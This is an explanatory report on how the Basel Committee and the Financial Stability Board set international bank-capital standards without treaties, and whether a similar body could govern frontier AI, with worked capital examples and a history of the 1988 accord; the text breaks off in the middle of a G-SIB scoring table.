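# The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board as models for international AI rules

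## What are the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors that sets minimum standards for banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded it at the end of 1974. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard setters on risks to the whole financial system. The G20, the group of the world's largest economies, set it up in 2009. Both have their secretariats in Basel, Switzerland. Neither can make law, but most countries with large banks have written at least part of the Basel standards into their own rules. Some people now see this as a way to reach international rules for advanced AI.

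### Bank capital, and the fear of going first

The best-known Basel standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. It consists chiefly of shareholders' equity. Capital is a source of funding rather than a reserve of cash, so the bank may have lent all of it out. For example, a bank with loans of 100 might have raised 92 from depositors, whom it must repay in full, and 8 in capital from shareholders, to whom it owes no fixed sum.

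| | Loans | Deposits | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| After a loss of 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |

If borrowers default on 5, the shareholders lose more than half their stake and the depositors lose nothing. If they default on 10, the bank owes 92 but owns only 90, and the missing 2 has to come from the depositors, a deposit insurance fund or taxpayers. Depositors who expect this have good reason to withdraw early, and a bank that has lent their money out for years cannot pay them all at once.

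Regulators therefore set minimums for capital, which they measure in two ways. The leverage ratio, which the Committee added after the 2007–09 financial crisis, compares capital with all of a bank's assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, regardless of their risk. The older measure, the capital ratio, divides capital by risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of a bank's assets after multiplying each by a percentage that reflects its assumed riskiness. If every loan in the example has a weight of 100%, the capital ratio is 8%, the minimum in the Committee's first capital accord, of 1988. If half the loans have a weight of 50%, risk-weighted assets drop to 75 and the ratio rises to 10.7%, although the bank has the same borrowers and the same 8 of equity. Much of the argument over bank rules is about how to set these weights.

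Real banks often have less equity relative to their assets than the bank in the example. Hernández de Cos (2026), general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks), put equity at 6.1% of total assets for a sample of internationally active banks, up from 3.5% in 2011, in the speech *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*. The best-quality capital was 14.3% of risk-weighted assets.

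A government that raises its capital requirement alone fears that its banks will lose business to foreign banks, and that the risky lending will continue under another country's weaker rules. Suppose a bank earns 1 a year on its loans. With equity of 8, its return on equity is 12.5%. With equity of 12, the return is about 8.3%, or slightly more, since the bank pays interest on fewer deposits. The bank can try to make up the difference by charging borrowers more, but they may then turn to a foreign bank whose home regulator still requires only 8. In its own account of the 1988 accord, the Basel Committee says it aimed both to make the banking system more stable and to end the "competitive inequality" that came from differing national requirements.

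Banks' claims on foreigners exceeded $37 trillion in mid-2025, according to *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025), a speech by the Basel Committee's secretary general at the time. In *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board* (2026), the FSB's secretary general said that a country could ignore these international links if it let no capital in or out, but that most FSB members are open economies that cannot realistically act alone.

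The fear may be less well founded than bankers suggest. Hernández de Cos reviewed studies of the reforms that followed the 2007–09 financial crisis and found that some banks lent less at first, but that total lending grew in most countries and banks' cost of raising capital fell. However, many countries tightened their rules at roughly the same time, so these results do not show what would happen to a country that tightened alone.

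### How the Basel Committee works

The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which include Hong Kong and the European Union as well as countries. The member list in its *Organisation and governance* includes four institutions from the United States, among them the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and two from China. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia also have seats. Russia's central bank is still on the list but has lost its access to BIS meetings. Every member is a central bank or a bank supervisor, so finance ministries, parliaments and banks have no seat.

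The Basel Committee (2018) sets out its procedure in a short charter. Each member institution sends one senior official, typically a head of supervision or a deputy governor, who should have the authority to commit it. These officials generally meet three times a year, while specialists from the same institutions do the drafting in standing groups and temporary task forces. The Committee decides by consensus, with no voting formula or extra weight for large banking systems, so in principle Luxembourg's supervisor can block a standard just as the Federal Reserve can.

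The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Committee. It appoints the chair, approves the charter, sets the general direction of the Committee's work and endorses major decisions. Its members are the heads of the institutions that sit on the Committee, so they are mostly overseeing their own subordinates. The BIS provides a small secretariat, and most of its professional staff are on temporary secondment from member institutions. The Committee has no international inspectors and no court.

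The Committee's charter requires it to consult the public on proposed standards. It publishes a draft and invites written comments, normally for 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments. It then posts the comments on its website unless a respondent asks for confidentiality, but it has no duty to follow them. In October the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against "window dressing", in which large banks trim their balance sheets around reporting dates to look less important than they are. On the same day it opened a consultation on how to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which face extra requirements because their failure could damage the world financial system.

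Under its charter, the Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force." Members instead commit to applying the standards at home by an agreed date, letting officials from other members review how they have done so, and pursuing the interests of global stability "and not solely national interests" while they sit on the Committee. The standards are minimum requirements for internationally active banks, and any member may set stricter requirements for its own banks. The full set of standards now runs to about 1,850 pages.

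### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB has a broader membership than the Basel Committee and is closer to politics. It has about 70 members, drawn from 24 countries and jurisdictions and from international bodies, including the Basel Committee. Finance ministries are members alongside central banks and market regulators, so a change of government in a large country soon affects what the members can agree on. The FSB's secretary general described the recent strains as "a change in consensus" rather than a collapse of cooperation. The FSB, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, also decides by consensus, and its plenary meets in person only twice a year. It keeps in touch with about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups (FSB, 2025). Roughly, the G20 gives political direction, the FSB turns it into a programme and monitors progress, and the Basel Committee writes the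 detailed standards for banks.

### From a committee text to one bank

The extra capital requirement for G-SIBs shows how a Basel standard comes to be applied to a particular firm. The Committee's members agreed on a method that scores large banks on several indicators and sorts them into buckets, each with its own capital requirement. The FSB publishes the resulting list every year. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reported that the 2025 list had 29 banks. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up a bucket, to a higher requirement, and Deutsche Bank moved down one.

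The Basel Committee's standards bind these banks only through the legal rules of each jurisdiction. Bank of America has to hold the extra capital because a US regulation requires it, and US regulators may ask for more than the Committee's minimum. Under the charter, each jurisdiction is to bring a standard into its legal framework through its own rule-making process, and should match the standard as closely as it can where an exact copy is impossible.

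The legislature's role depends on the country. In the United States, Congress has empowered the banking agencies by statute to set capital requirements. The agencies publish a draft rule, collect comments and issue the final version. Congress does not vote on the Basel text, although it can question the regulators, change the statute or overturn the rule. In Britain, Parliament has also delegated the power, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes most of the detail. Esho mentioned two recent cases of regulators reshaping capital rules themselves: Britain's simpler regime for small banks and Australia's phasing out of one type of capital instrument. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, pass the main capital rules as legislation, so politicians can amend them clause by clause.

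Legislators thus act either before the Committee sets a standard, when they give a regulator its powers, or afterwards, when they vote on a bill that contains the standard. They take no part in setting it. By the time a parliament such as the EU's debates the bill, officials from the world's main banking centres have already agreed on a text, and changing the standard means departing from that text.

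The individual bank's supervisor takes the last step. The bank in the earlier example has 100 of loans, all weighted at 100%, and 8 of equity. Suppose its supervisor concludes that the loans are riskier than the bank had assumed and requires a ratio of 10%. The bank can raise 2 from shareholders, or it can sell 20 of loans and repay 20 of deposits, which leaves 8 of equity against 80 of loans, a ratio of 10%. The supervisor then checks that the bank has done one or the other. The bank cannot avoid the requirement by objecting that Basel decisions lack legal force, because its duty is now a domestic one.

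### Soft law and salience

Lawyers call texts like the Basel standards soft law, meaning written commitments that have no legal force but that the parties expect one another to follow. Once a country's regulator or parliament adopts a standard, though, it is legally binding on the banks there.

*The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), a book chapter on why the system survived the financial crisis, gives several reasons for the preference for non-binding standards. Central bankers and supervisors have no authority to bind their states by treaty. They can revise non-binding standards faster as markets change, and they can fit them to very different legal systems. The chapter adds that governments, their regulators and their banks want other countries constrained enough to prevent a "competition in laxity", while keeping some freedom to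 bend the standards at home when compliance hurts them.

A rule with no legal force is binding in practice when those it addresses mostly adopt it anyway, because departing from it would harm them. For instance, foreign regulators might put extra requirements on banks from a country with weak rules. The evidence on whether a given standard binds in this sense is often mixed. Esho reported that the credit-risk and operational-risk parts of the latest Basel package were in force in more than 80% of member jurisdictions by the autumn of 2025, though the agreed starting date had been 1 January 2023.

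Salience also matters for the comparison with AI. It is how much attention the public and elected politicians pay to an issue, and bank capital usually gets little. When the Basel Committee (2026) met in May, it dealt with a report on technology risk management, a review of its standard on banks' cryptoassets and possible updates to its principles on liquidity risk. It announced all of this on its website, so the work is not secret even though few people follow it.

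Some observers think that a lack of attention protects these bodies. In November 2024, Petrou (2024), an analyst of financial regulation, wrote in the opinion piece *Why the World Needs a Financial Stability Board That Isn't This* that Donald Trump had so far spared the FSB, "likely only because it has yet to come to his attention". This is a guess about Trump's thinking, but Petrou also noted that two Republicans competing to chair the relevant committee of the House of Representatives were already attacking the FSB, so its members cannot count on being left alone.

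### The claim about AI

This report examines the claim that countries could govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, through the same kind of body. This would be a committee of national regulators that agrees on minimum standards by consensus. It would have no legal power and would rely on its members to put the standards into force at home.

A chair of each body has suggested an international approach to AI, though neither set out a design for an institution in these remarks. In January 2024 Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, told the *Financial Times* that the world might "to a certain extent leverage from this experience" in dealing with AI (Prakash, 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). In August 2026 Bailey, the FSB's chair, warned that frontier models could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks, and called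 on authorities to support the safe and responsible release of such models "on a global basis" (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

The model is attractive partly because the problem in AI seems similar to the one in banking. A government that makes its own AI developers test a model for longer before release has to worry that a foreign rival will release first, much as a government that raises capital requirements worries about competition from foreign banks. A common minimum would ease both worries. American and Chinese officials already sit on the Basel Committee together and work from the same text. A committee can also start without a treaty, which governments would have to negotiate and ratify while the technology kept changing. It would need officials who trust one another enough to agree on a standard and have the power to make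 it a rule at home.

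## How did twelve countries agree on bank capital rules without a treaty?

The Basel Committee was more than thirteen years old when it published its first capital standard in July 1988. Until then its members had mostly exchanged information and divided supervisory work among themselves. In early 1986 they still saw a common capital requirement as a distant goal. The United States and Britain then wrote their own version and invited the other countries to follow it, and the members agreed on a common requirement before the end of 1987. Scholars disagree about whether the others followed because they had come to see the problem the same way or because the Americans left them little choice.

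### Herstatt and the first meeting

Bankhaus Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne with about $800 million in assets. It was small by international standards, but it traded heavily in foreign currencies, a business that had become riskier since governments gave up fixed exchange rates in the early 1970s. Herstatt lost so much on these trades that German regulators revoked its licence on 26 June 1974.

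German regulators shut Herstatt at 4 p.m., which was 10 a.m. in New York. According to *Basel III A*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014), the hour mattered because other banks had already delivered their side of that day's currency trades. Herstatt was due to pay them in dollars in New York later that day, but the payments were never made.

A bank that had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million Deutschmarks for $10 million, for example, would have handed over the marks in Germany in the morning and expected the dollars in New York that afternoon. Because Herstatt closed between the two payments, the seller would have lost the whole $10 million, except for whatever it later recovered from the liquidators. If Herstatt had closed the night before, the seller would have kept its marks and lost only the cost of finding a new buyer. Bankers still call the danger of a trading partner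 failing between the two payments Herstatt risk. McNamara and colleagues put the losses of all Herstatt's trading partners at about $600 million.

Franklin National Bank, the twentieth-largest bank in the United States, had also lost money on currencies. Regulators declared it insolvent that October, in what was then the largest bank failure in American history.

Supervisors were not used to handling such cases together. Peter Cooke, the Bank of England official who chaired the Basel Committee from 1977 to 1988, said in 1981 that it was hard to realise "how little contact there was at that time" between supervisors in the major countries (quoted in US General Accounting Office, *International Coordination of Bank Supervision*, 1986). The main exception was in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, where supervisors from the six member countries had an informal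 group.

In September 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten decided to set up a committee with a wider membership. According to the chapter *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, they announced that it would step up the exchange of information and, where appropriate, tighten the rules on banks' foreign exchange positions. The committee first met in February 1975, chaired by George Blunden of the Bank of England.

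### The Concordat

The Committee first considered who should supervise a bank's foreign offices, a question that Herstatt had made urgent. For example, should the Italian or the British supervisor watch over an Italian bank's office in London? Members agreed on an answer in September 1975, in the *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (Basel Committee, 1975), which soon became known as the Concordat. Its two principles were that no foreign office should escape supervision and that both the home and host countries should consider the supervision adequate.

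The Concordat divided the work by type of office and type of problem. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company under local law. Liquidity is a bank's ability to make the payments that are due now, and solvency is its ability to cover all its debts in the long run. GAO described the division and the changes that the Committee made to it in 1983:

| Foreign office | Main supervisor of liquidity | Main supervisor of solvency, 1975 | Main supervisor of solvency, 1983 |
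|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Host country | Parent country | Parent country |
| Subsidiary | Host country | Host country | Both jointly |

The Committee made the changes partly because of Banco Ambrosiano, an Italian bank that failed in 1982. Its Luxembourg subsidiary was technically a holding company rather than a bank, so neither Italy nor Luxembourg had supervised it. The members had decided in 1975 that no office should escape supervision, but without agreeing on what counted as a bank.

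Joint responsibility for subsidiaries also reflected consolidated supervision, a principle the Committee had adopted in 1978. The parent country's supervisor adds up a bank's business around the world and applies its own standards to the total, so a bank cannot avoid a strict capital requirement at home by lending through an office in a laxer country. But two banks competing for the same customer in New York may still face different requirements because one is based in Chicago and the other in Tokyo. Consolidated supervision therefore probably made the differences between national capital rules matter more.

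At this stage the members did not want to write common rules. Several told GAO that setting minimum standards for supervision would exceed the Committee's authority or infringe on national sovereignty. The Committee offered "best practices" for supervisors to consider on currency trading and lending to risky countries. It also worked in considerable secrecy and did not publish the Concordat until 1981.

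### Congress demands more capital

Banks' capital had meanwhile been shrinking relative to their business. In June 1982 the Committee called on supervisors not to let this ratio fall any further at the major banks, whatever its current level. Members could not agree on more than this because they defined capital in different ways.

That August, Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. Large American banks had lent heavily to these governments, and it was doubtful whether their capital would cover the losses. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtor countries, needed more money from its members. Many in Congress saw the American contribution as a bailout of the banks and wanted stricter regulation in return.

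The result was the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983 (U.S. Congress, 1983), which required the banking agencies to ensure that American banks had enough capital and reserves to absorb potential losses on their foreign loans. Tougher rules for American banks alone would have helped their foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks, which traditionally operated with much less capital. In section 908 (12 USC 3907, 1983), Congress therefore also told the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen their banks' capital.

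The Act also provided for the GAO review of bank supervision, after the chairman of the House banking committee complained about the secrecy around the Basel Committee. The auditors received selected documents but no minutes, and were turned away from an international conference of supervisors in 1984.

In 1984, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker suggested a minimum leverage ratio of 5%, with no risk weights, to the central bank governors in Basel, but they rejected it.

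The Committee instead began measuring how much capital the big banks had. It drew up several definitions, from shareholders' equity alone to broader ones that included reserves for loan losses and some kinds of debt, and calculated ratios for a sample of banks from each country. This was necessary because the same bank could look strong under one country's rules and weak under another's. Suppose a bank bought its head office decades ago for 1 million and could now sell it for 10 million. Some countries let the bank count the gain of 9 million as capital, while others required it to value the building at its purchase price. Countries also disagreed about whether to compare capital with assets or with liabilities, and about how much capital was enough.

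GAO reported in February 1986 that the Committee regarded narrowing the differences between national standards as a "longer term goal". Several members had told GAO that legal, tax and historical differences made common standards very difficult.

### The US–UK proposal

By then, American regulators had published their own plan. In January 1986 they proposed adding a requirement that took account of how risky a bank's assets were and of commitments, such as guarantees, that do not appear on its balance sheet. American banks responded by pointing out how much business they stood to lose if foreign banks did not have to meet the same requirement (Lichtenstein, 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*).

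The regulators then turned to the Bank of England, which had used a risk-weighted ratio for several years. After three months of talks in Washington and London, the two sides announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. In its notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, the Bank of England (1987) said it hoped the proposal would give other countries, "notably Japan", a basis to follow. The Bank also acknowledged that the proposal drew on two years of work in the Basel Committee.

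The *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (Bank of England and Federal Reserve, 1987) set out five risk weights, from 0 to 100%, and a common definition of "primary capital", the kind that can absorb losses while a bank stays in business. It did not set the minimum ratio. The regulators intended to set one later for all banks in both countries, and to give each bank a confidential ratio of its own, which would usually be higher.

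The proposal put pressure on other countries in two ways. New York and London were the most important centres of international banking, so a foreign group that owned a bank in either city could expect to face the new requirement there. The two governments were also defining capital without consulting anyone else, and their definition was especially awkward for Japan. Japanese banks owned large amounts of company shares, which they had bought long ago and still recorded at the original price. Japan's supervisors let them count 70% of the unrealised gains as capital. The Americans and British thought that gains on long-term investments did not qualify as primary capital, and proposed to consider them only in a secondary assessment.

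But the threat was weaker than it looked. Lichtenstein notes that the American agencies published draft rules but put off final action until more countries had joined. American banks had objected to tougher rules that their competitors did not face, and a deal with Britain alone met only part of that objection.

Japan reached an agreement with the United States and the United Kingdom later in 1987. The remaining members of the Basel Committee then faced what *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* calls a fait accompli. If they failed to agree, the three largest financial powers might well go ahead with a standard the others had not helped to write. The Committee's negotiations sped up, and in December it published *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (Basel Committee, 1987) for comment. The Federal Reserve announced the framework as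 the joint work of "12 leading industrial countries" (Federal Reserve, 1987). The Group of Ten has eleven members despite its name, and Luxembourg was the twelfth country on the Committee.

The consultation changed at least one important feature. The Committee had asked whether to treat loans to governments and banks in all foreign countries as riskier than domestic ones, or to pick out a group of countries with good credit. Banks overwhelmingly preferred the second option, and the EEC countries had already committed to treating one another's governments and banks alike. The Committee chose the members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, plus a few countries with special lending arrangements with the IMF. The dividing line was crude, since a three-year loan to a bank in Turkey, an OECD member, required a fifth of the capital of the same loan to a bank in Brazil.

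### The 1988 accord

The governors endorsed the final text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basel Committee, 1988), in July 1988. It required internationally active banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, with an interim minimum of 7.25% at the end of 1990. At least half of the capital had to be core capital, or tier 1, made up of shareholders' equity and published reserves.

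The calculation for a bank with four kinds of assets looks like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of OECD governments | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Loans to companies | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Total | 450 | | 260 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets of 260, or 20.8, and at least 10.4 of that must be core capital. If it sells 50 in company loans and buys government bonds with the money, its risk-weighted assets fall to 210 and its requirement falls to 16.8. If it guarantees a company's debt of 10, the guarantee counts like a loan and adds 0.8 to the requirement.

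The requirement was less demanding than the 8% figure suggests. In the example, the required capital of 20.8 is only 4.6% of the bank's total assets. The minimum core capital is half that, so a bank at the minimum would lose all its core capital if its assets fell in value by 2.3%.

The other half of the requirement could consist of supplementary capital, or tier 2, which the members defined broadly enough to accommodate their different traditions. The British, for example, regarded subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors, as comparable to equity. The accord let banks use it for up to a quarter of the minimum requirement, or 5.2 in the example. Japanese banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares, so a bank that had bought shares for 8 and could now sell them for 18 added 4.5 to its supplementary capital. That was less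 than the 70% Japan had allowed, but still a real concession compared with the US–UK proposal. Each country could decide which of these elements to accept from its own banks.

The 8% figure was a compromise too. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* cites two historians on its origin. Charles Goodhart thought it "emerged naturally", because most banks already had ratios of around 7–10%. Alexis Drach found earlier suggestions of 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. French and Japanese banks had too little capital to meet the levels under discussion, and American and British banks could meet them only by counting subordinated debt as capital. Only the Swiss seem to have had no difficulty. So the members chose a standard that required some banks to adjust but most could reach within four and a half years.

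All twelve countries accepted the text, although two disagreed with parts of it. One thought that only core capital should count and said it would keep pressing for this. The other wanted to extend the lower weight for mortgages to other loans secured on property. The Committee printed both views as footnotes, without naming the countries.

The twelve countries agreed by stating what their supervisors intended to do. The accord let each country choose the legal method for putting the rules into effect. In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that all the Group of Ten's banks with substantial international business met the accord's minimum capital requirement. Many countries outside the Committee also adopted the accord.

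### Shared expertise or American power?

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gave the first influential explanation, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989). He argued that supervisors had come to recognise the same risks in international banking, and that the United States and Britain then led them to an agreement. There is good evidence for the first part. By 1980 an EEC advisory committee had devised a ratio with weights of 0, 20 and 100%, and some officials sat on two or three of the European and Basel committees at once. The Basel Committee was using risk weights in its bank comparisons a year before the US–UK announcement. *History of the Basel Committee and its Membership* (BIS, 2001) also credits close personal contacts between supervisors with helping them deal with individual banks in trouble.

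But shared expertise explains the form of the accord better than its timing. Much of this work was under way in 1984, when the governors turned Volcker down, and in early 1986, when a common standard still seemed far off. The experts also never agreed on a definition of capital, which is why tier 2 is largely a list of items that individual countries already counted. If Kapstein is right, years of informal meetings laid the groundwork for the agreement, but it took two powerful members to bring it about.

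David Andrew Singer's *Capital Rules* (2004) better explains the American timing. Singer argues that regulators face two domestic demands. Voters and legislators want stable banks and blame the regulator when banks get into trouble. The banks want to be competitive and complain to legislators when rules cost them business. A regulator can usually satisfy both demands. But after a financial shock, when lightly regulated foreign banks are also gaining ground, there may be no domestic rule that satisfies both, so the regulator looks for an international one.

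This is close to what happened in Washington. The debt crisis led Congress to demand more capital, American banks objected to bearing the cost alone, and their regulators went to London within a year of publishing the domestic plan. Informality mattered because regulators could negotiate directly, without asking their legislatures to approve a treaty. But Singer's argument does little to explain why Japan's regulators agreed. Japanese banks were expanding abroad with low capital, and the public was not demanding stricter rules. Something else must have led the regulators to agree, and American power is an obvious candidate.

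Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors treat that power as the main explanation in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998). They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about the debt crisis without putting American banks at a disadvantage, so they shifted part of the cost onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. The deal with Britain made this possible by threatening to shut banks that did not comply out of the two main financial centres. Japan would have preferred no agreement, but that was no longer an option. In this account, the accord did not solve a problem common to all its members, and the Committee mostly gave a respectable form to an American demand.

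The 1983 Act, the complaints of American banks and the mention of Japan in the British notice all fit this account. The final terms fit it less well, because Japan won partial recognition of its banks' unrealised gains and every country got years to adjust. In the published US–UK documents, the two countries hope that others will follow and do not threaten to exclude anyone, although negotiators may have been blunter in private. Drach's research also suggests that most European members wanted to strengthen their own banks and bring European rules closer together. For them the American initiative was at least partly welcome. Oatley and Nabors therefore explain Japan's position better than that of the Committee as a whole.

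Beth Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) also starts from the dominant financial centre but gives threats a smaller role. She argues that when such a centre changes its rules, other countries respond according to their incentives. If customers and investors reward firms that meet the new standard, other countries adopt it voluntarily. If lax rules are more profitable but harm the dominant centre, that centre has to apply pressure. Simmons placed bank capital in the first group, since banks prefer to deal with other banks that look safe. On this account, American power would have worked mainly through the market, with the Committee in a supporting role.

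If the market rewarded capital so reliably, though, American regulators could have raised their own requirement in 1986 and waited for other countries to catch up. Instead they postponed their plan so they could negotiate with Britain, and then postponed the joint version until more countries joined. They and their banks evidently feared that foreign competitors would profit from staying below the standard. Simmons's argument may apply better to the years after 1988, when a bank that missed the 8% minimum stood out from its competitors.

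Unlike the Basel Committee, the EEC was founded by treaty and could pass directives that bound its members. In 1972 the European Commission drafted a broad directive that would have regulated banks' solvency and liquidity, but member countries objected. The version they adopted in 1977 required new banks to have "adequate minimum own funds" and required supervisors to calculate ratios for observation only. The EEC did not get a common minimum capital ratio until 1989, when it largely copied the Basel accord into European law.

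Legal powers were thus not enough to produce a capital standard, and neither was expertise, since some of the same experts served on both sides. The Basel Committee succeeded first because the United States and Britain, home to the leading financial centres, had shown that they might go ahead without the other members. Their power probably explains why agreement came in 1987 rather than much later. The Committee contributed a capital measure that was nearly ready to use and a forum where the ten other countries could negotiate terms they were willing to apply at home.

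## What did the Financial Stability Board add after 2008?

At the worst point of the financial crisis, in September 2008, the Basel capital rules were twenty years old but covered only banks. American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had promised to compensate banks if securities backed by mortgages and other loans lost value. It could not keep those promises, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent its collapse. Some of the banks had bought AIG's protection because it reduced the capital that the Basel rules required of them. Each bank's supervisor saw a well-insured bank, but someone had to look at banks and insurers together to notice that so many banks relied on the same firm.

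Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, wrote in the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) that the collapse of a few large institutions had quickly done damage worldwide, and that governments and central banks had to intervene on a huge scale, which increased public debt. Central bankers and supervisors could not decide on their own how much public money to spend on rescues, so any lasting solution needed the support of finance ministers and heads of government.

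### From Forum to Board

A body with a view across the financial sector already existed before 2008. In February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum. They followed recommendations by Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, according to the FSB (2018). Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), a think-tank paper, describes the Forum's aim as coordinating the work on international standards. For the first time, most of the bodies that write those standards met in one group, including the Basel Committee and its counterparts for insurance and securities markets.

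The Forum had been meeting for nine years when the crisis came, so the lack of a meeting place cannot be the whole explanation. But its members came mostly from rich countries, and mainland China, India and Brazil had no seat. Members had not promised to apply particular standards or to let one another check whether they did. The Forum answered to finance ministers and central bank governors, so heads of government had little reason to follow its work.

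G20 leaders first met in November 2008. At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, they turned the Forum into the FSB, with a broader mandate and "a stronger institutional basis". All G20 countries are now members. China is represented by its finance ministry, central bank and banking regulator. Larger economies get more seats in the plenary, the FSB's decision-making body, but because the plenary decides by consensus, an extra seat lets a country send another representative to the discussion without giving it an extra vote.

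The FSB had no legal existence of its own for almost four years. In January 2013 it became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, which let it act in its own name but gave it no power over its members. Under article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations."

Most countries still have no seat on the FSB. A coalition of campaigners objected to this in New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013), arguing that the rules would be legitimate only if all countries could see them as their own. The coalition also discussed the usual objections to admitting more countries, which are that a much larger plenary would be unmanageable and that outsiders might refuse the commitments members make. It replied that nobody could know whether outsiders would refuse until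 the FSB had invited them. The FSB instead consults non-members through its regional groups.

### How a risk becomes a recommendation

The FSB's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes three stages of work, each with its own committee. One committee looks for weaknesses in the financial system and helps the IMF work through extreme but plausible scenarios. Another considers what regulators should do about those weaknesses. A third tracks whether members have done it and prepares the FSB's progress reports to the G20.

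The FSB usually leaves detailed rules to others. Under its charter, it develops standards itself only where no existing body covers the subject or where the problem cuts across several sectors. Otherwise it coordinates the specialist bodies, which report to it but keep their independence. For instance, the FSB can urge the Basel Committee to look at a problem but cannot order it to raise a capital requirement.

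Investment funds illustrate the whole process. Many funds let investors withdraw money at short notice but own bonds that may take weeks to sell. When the pandemic spread in March 2020, investors rushed for cash and central banks had to step in to calm the markets. The FSB recommended how such funds should prepare for withdrawals, and the international body of securities regulators worked on more detailed guidance. Changing the rules was then up to national regulators. In October 2025, Quarles's review still found gaps.

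When they join, members commit to keeping their financial sectors open and transparent, implementing international standards, undergoing periodic peer reviews and taking part in the FSB's monitoring. Under the charter, these commitments create no obligations. According to Quarles's review, each jurisdiction decides when and how to act, but since every recommendation needs consensus, the FSB expects members to carry out what they agreed to.

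### Basel III

While the G20 was setting up the FSB, the Basel Committee was rewriting its capital rules. It published the new standard, Basel III, in 2010 and completed it in 2017.

The 2010 package kept the 1988 minimum for total capital, 8% of risk-weighted assets, but changed what could count toward it. Under the old accord, up to half could be supplementary capital, such as subordinated debt, which had absorbed few losses while banks stayed open. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* now sets the minimum for common equity, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, at 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. All banks must also have a "conservation buffer" of common equity equal to another 2.5%. A bank that uses part of this buffer can stay open, but it must limit its dividends until it has rebuilt the buffer.

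The package also introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3% and the Committee's first liquidity standards. A bank must own enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and must fund its long-term lending mostly from sources unlikely to disappear within a year. National regulators can require a further capital buffer when lending is booming.

The 2017 package dealt mainly with internal models, the statistical models that banks develop and use, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate the capital they must hold. Basel II, the Committee's 2004 accord, had let large banks calculate many of their risk weights this way, and different banks could assign very different weights to similar loans. The Committee responded with an "output floor", which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give, even if its models produce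 a lower figure.

In the Committee's example, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 with its own models and 140 with the standard method. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. Its minimum capital, 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from about 6.1 to 8.1. A country may also bar its banks from using their own models and still comply with the standard.

### Scoring the largest banks

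Basel III did not solve the problem of banks so large that governments feel compelled to rescue them. Creditors who expect a rescue will lend to such a bank at low interest rates, even if it takes big risks. In response, the FSB published its first list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in November 2011.

The scoring method, set out in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is. A bank can lower its score by becoming smaller or simpler but not by lending more prudently. The Committee collects data from the world's 75 largest banks and a few others. For each of 13 indicators, it calculates each bank's share of the total in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

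Take a bank with total exposures, meaning its assets and off-balance-sheet commitments, of €2,246 billion. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of current data, gives a total of €112,282 billion for the sample at the end of 2024. The bank's share is 2%, so it scores 200 for size. Suppose its other results are as follows:

| Category (20% each) | What it measures | Score |
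|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | Dealings with other financial firms; securities issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting, trading volume | 400 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, trading securities | 450 |
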